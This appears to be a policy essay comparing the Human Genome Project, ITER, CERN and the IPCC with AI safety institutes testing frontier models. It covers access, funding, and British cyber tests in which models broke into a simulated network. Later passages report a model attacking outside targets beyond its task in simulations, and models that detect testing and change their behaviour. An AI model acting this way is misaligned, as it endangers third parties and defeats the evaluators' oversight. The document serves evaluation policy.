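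By May 2000, Strivens reported, the public centres had 85 percent of the genome in draft. *Progress, Challenges, and Surprises in Annotating the Human Genome* credits competition from Celera for this speed, noting that the project had sequenced less than 15 percent in the 11 years before it. The comparison is a little unfair to the public centres, which had spent much of that time making maps and developing cheaper methods. In early 1996 they still had 99 percent of the sequence to do, but Maxson Jones and colleagues report that two of the project's leading scientists, John Sulston and Robert Waterston, already believed they could finish before 2005 by gradually improving their existing methods. The public centres could also buy the same new machines as Celera. But the extra money and new deadlines came so soon after Venter's announcement that Celera probably deserves much of the credit for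 the early draft.

### Who won

The public project's data-sharing rules gave Celera an advantage. Under the Bermuda Principles, the public centres posted their sequence online, so Celera could download it and add it to its own. The centres could not do the same with Celera's data, because they had to publish whatever they used and Celera's terms forbade redistribution. Talks about working together failed in early 2000, largely over how long Celera could keep exclusive rights to the combined data.

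*Genomic Approaches to the Genetics of Alcoholism* describes how Celera assembled its genome from its own sequences of random DNA fragments and the public data. Celera had planned to cover the genome ten times by itself, but stopped at about five and made up some of the difference with public sequence. In 2002 Waterston, Sulston and Eric Lander argued that the public data Celera used preserved much of the order the public centres had worked out, so Celera had not shown that its method worked alone. Celera's scientists disagreed, and in 2004 they published an assembly that used only their own data.

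In March 2000 the American president and the British prime minister declared that the human genome sequence should be freely available to scientists everywhere. In June they presented the public project's draft and Celera's together, which let both sides avoid a public defeat. The public project did better after that, finishing its sequence in 2003 while Celera found it increasingly hard to sell data that others gave away. Venter left Celera in 2002, and in 2005 the company put its human data in the public databases too. But the public project's mouse genome, published in 2002, relied heavily on the whole-genome shotgun method, so Celera had a good claim to have won the argument over method.

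### ITER and the fusion companies

ITER's private competitors mostly appeared after its members had settled the design. ITER had previously planned to start the reactor briefly in 2025, at low power and with much of the equipment missing. The 2024 plan drops that step so that research can begin with a more complete machine, and delays operation with the full fuel mix by four years, to 2039. By mid-2025, investors had put nearly $10 billion into about fifty fusion companies, several of which promise to sell electricity well before 2039.

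Commonwealth Fusion Systems, which grew out of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is the closest private comparison to ITER. Its SPARC reactor has the same basic shape as ITER but uses newer superconductors that can produce stronger magnetic fields. If the ratio of plasma pressure to magnetic pressure stays the same, the fusion power from each cubic metre rises with the fourth power of the field. SPARC is designed for 12.2 tesla at the centre of the plasma, compared with 5.3 in ITER, so each cubic metre could in theory produce (12.2/5.3)⁴, or about 28, times as much power. SPARC's designers chose a lower pressure ratio than ITER's but still expect up to 140 megawatts from about a fortieth of the volume, while ITER is meant to produce 500 megawatts. ITER's members could not have designed it around these superconductors, because nobody was making enough of them at the time.

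In January 2026 Commonwealth installed the first of SPARC's 18 main magnets and said it expected to start the machine in 2027. Helion, whose design is quite different, reported in February that its Polaris prototype had fused deuterium and tritium and reached 150 million degrees Celsius. It has promised to supply Microsoft with electricity from 2028. As of February, neither company had got more energy out of fusion than it used to heat the fuel. Private deadlines slip as well. Commonwealth originally hoped to have SPARC running in 2025.

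ITER has tried to make itself useful to these companies. Its governing council encouraged closer contact in late 2023, and in May 2024 ITER invited the companies to a workshop at the site. Its engineers can advise them on qualifying suppliers, licensing a reactor and avoiding mistakes like the cracked cooling pipes. SPARC's designers had already relied on a heat-loss formula that scientists working on ITER had fitted to data from public machines. As in the genome race, more knowledge goes from the public project to the companies than comes back. ITER loses little because it has nothing to sell, but its members own many of the inventions and may want their own industries to benefit first.

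ITER's results could still matter even if SPARC works first. SPARC is designed for pulses of about ten seconds, whereas ITER's should last several minutes, and ITER will test ways to breed tritium, a fuel that hardly exists in nature. A slow public project can still be worthwhile if it does work that its competitors need but have little reason to do themselves.

### Why CERN and the IPCC could take their time

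CERN has had no commercial competitor in its core work because discoveries in particle physics may have no practical use for decades, and CERN has to publish them. Its rivals have been other public laboratories, above all Fermilab near Chicago, whose physicists also looked for the Higgs boson until their collider closed in 2011. Such rivalry can be intense, but the loser can still read the winner's papers and build on them. CERN does lose programmers to companies that pay more, but physicists who want to work on a large collider have almost nowhere else to go.

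The IPCC can take six or seven years over a report because the answers to its main questions change slowly. In 1979 a panel of American scientists estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would eventually warm the world by 1.5 to 4.5 degrees Celsius. In 2021 the IPCC gave a likely range of 2.5 to 4 degrees. A government with an old report would have had a less precise estimate, but not a badly wrong one. Climate is an average over decades, so a few more years of measurements seldom change the conclusions. Even when governments wanted a report sooner, on the effects of 1.5 degrees of warming, it took about two and a half years.

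Exxon's scientists made fairly accurate projections of global warming from the late 1970s onwards, but for years the company publicly cast doubt on such projections. University scientists could measure the same atmosphere without Exxon's cooperation, and they reached similar conclusions.

### Studying something a competitor owns

AI safety institutes cannot reproduce what a company withholds, as the public centres did when they sequenced the same genes that Celera had kept to itself. No institute can make its own copy of GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's strongest public model, so it depends on OpenAI for access to the model while trying to keep up with the company's releases. OpenAI chooses when testing begins and which version the testers see, and it can end the arrangement if it dislikes the results. None of the four projects faced a competitor with this much control.

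Most of the access is voluntary, even where governments have announced formal programmes. In August 2026 the White House completed a framework for testing whether new models can carry out cyberattacks. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, reports that developers are invited but not required to take part. The White House had not released the framework by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Other institutes therefore could not match their tests to it, and outsiders could not judge its quality.

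A developer can also offer access too limited to be useful, which is the concern behind Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence*. A tester who can only query the public version of a model will mostly learn how well its safeguards work. To find out what a criminal could do after getting past them, the tester needs a version without safeguards. Even full access may not be enough, because recent models can detect that they are being tested and change their behaviour. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* argues that a tester with the model's weights and training logs would still have this problem. That is probably too pessimistic, since those materials should at least help researchers look for signs that a model is behaving differently under test.

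The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* complains that claims about the safety of AI systems rest entirely on tests by the developers or by contractors they choose. "Entirely" is an exaggeration, given the British institute's published results, but the basic complaint is fair, because a contractor that wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. The Federation proposes an independent clearinghouse that would accredit and fund evaluators, so that they would depend less on the companies they test.

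### Money and people

Microsoft's planned spending on infrastructure in 2025 was roughly a thousand times the British institute's yearly funding. Most of that infrastructure serves customers, so the gap in research spending is smaller. The institute can also use public computers, which are enough for most evaluations. But a study of how a frontier model's goals change during training could require repeating an expensive part of the training, which no institute can afford to do often.

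Pay is a more constant problem. In 2025 the British institute advertised research jobs at up to about £145,000, which is high for the civil service. OpenAI's stock awards reportedly averaged about $1.5 million per employee that year. Some people accept the lower salary because they want to work in the public interest, or because an institute lets them examine models from several companies. But an institute that trains good evaluators should expect to lose some to the developers, and they will take detailed knowledge of its tests with them.

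Companies can help to fill these gaps with money, but their reasons for giving it matter. In 1994 the drug company Merck began paying Washington University to identify gene fragments and publish them, partly so that competitors could not gain exclusive control of them. Merck wanted to use the data, and nobody had asked the university to judge Merck's drugs. OpenAI's contribution to the Alignment Project is different because the research might show that OpenAI's own models are unsafe. This is a reason to keep companies from choosing the projects, as the fund does, and to make sure the programme could continue if any one of them left.

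### The December 2026 cyber tests

A single institute with good access can still do a great deal. The British institute spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, a simulated network for a fictional company that does sensitive research. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre, the British government's cyber defence agency, reviewed the design. The institute had deliberately left a weak route for models to find in its earlier simulations, but it did not do so in this one.

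OpenAI let the institute test GPT-6.2 Astra before release with the model's cyber safeguards turned off. The tests ran from 10 to 13 November, according to Constantin (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The institute also tested two older OpenAI models and published all the results on 1 December.

| Model | Completed runs in which it broke in | Median time | Median cost |
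|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

In April, the AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the institute's simulation of a small, weakly defended network. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) calls the change since then a rapid advance. The institute had expected Zero Energy to remain difficult for much longer. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July, so its models went from never breaking into that network to always doing so in about four months. Both Astra models formed hypotheses about the network, ran experiments and made their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its earlier simulations.

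Twelve runs are enough to show that the ability is real. If GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded only 78 percent of the time, it would have about a 1 in 20 chance of succeeding twelve times in a row, so its true success rate on this network is probably higher. The runs are weaker evidence about other networks. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that Zero Energy was smaller than most company networks and had automatic defences but no security staff trying to stop the intruder. A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than the institute intended, though they had no passwords.

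That error matters for how OpenAI classifies the model. A model can reach the company's "Critical" cyber threshold either by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems, or by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack, from start to finish, on a hardened target when given only a general goal. The British institute thinks its results support the "Critical" rating. The results are good evidence that the models can plan and complete an attack from a partial foothold, but weaker evidence that they can gain the foothold themselves. The institute plans to test the two situations separately in the next version.

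All twelve of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs would have cost about $2,000 at the median price. Model usage was therefore a trivial expense compared with five months of skilled work, so more computing power would not have helped much. Other institutes lack both the staff to build such a test and a developer willing to turn off the safeguards.

### Six months and eighteen days

The British institute published its results 18 days after it finished testing GPT-6.2 Astra. The Network held its third joint exercise in July 2025, and the full report came out in January 2026. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the Network, because its members wanted to improve their methods and had to reconcile grades in nine languages. Lessons about translation are still useful six months later, but a finding about what the newest model can do may be out of date by then.

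OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna in September, and GPT-6.2 Astra in November, about one round every two months. If the Network had tested GPT-5.6 Sol on Zero Energy in July and taken six months to report, governments would learn in January 2027 that the model could not break in. By then, two newer models would already have broken in on every completed run. Although accurate about GPT-5.6 Sol, the report would badly mislead governments about the danger.

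### Ways to test faster

A standing test team would save the most time. The institute's testing of GPT-6.2 Astra lasted four days, too short to recruit people, get them security clearances and negotiate with a developer. Two or three institutes could name their testers in advance, agree on terms with the main companies and practise together on open-weight models. Like the genome project's sequencing, this would probably work better with a few institutes than with ten. Staff from a second institute could also check the setup before the first run and might notice a mistake like the one in Zero Energy. Developers would worry about letting more people see an unreleased model, so the visitors should probably work on the host's computers.

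Reusable software is cheaper and easier to agree on. Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, calls for public, standardised testing tools with built-in checks of formal reasoning. He set up the American institute but now runs an AI company, so he may benefit if governments adopt the idea. In July NIST announced a platform that grades models on data nobody else has (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). The two approaches are compatible if the software is public and the questions stay private. A test can also remain useful after every new model passes it. Both Astra models solved Zero Energy, but the later one took little more than a third as long, so institutes could keep tracking how fast and cheaply models break in.

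Institutes can avoid building some test environments. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the British AI Security Institute tested it with Petri, a tool in which other AI models simulate the computer systems under attack. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model, when told only to complete a cyber evaluation, attacked outside targets more often than two earlier OpenAI models did. No real systems were at risk, and researchers can write a new scenario much faster than they can build a network. But the simulated systems may respond unrealistically, and a model that notices this may behave differently. Institutes could use such simulations to look for worrying behaviour, then build a realistic test for the worst cases.

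Legal access rights would help most where companies refuse to cooperate. A law that only required "access" could leave an institute with the public version of a model and two days to test it. A useful law would have to guarantee a version without safeguards, a minimum testing period and the right to publish. Testers would still need some help from the developer's engineers, who know how to get the best performance from the model. Legal rights are therefore more valuable as a fallback than as a replacement for good relations. They would also protect an institute that publishes an unwelcome result.

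AI could also do more of the institutes' own work. A model that can break into a hardened network can probably help to build one, write new tasks and read thousands of pages of logs. If this cut the time needed to build a simulation like Zero Energy from five months to one, an institute could build a new one between model releases. Developers will get faster in the same way, though, and they can use their best models months before anyone else. Institutes should therefore ask for early access to new models to help with their research as well as to test them. An open-weight model on the institute's own computers would be safer for writing private test questions, even if it were a few months behind.
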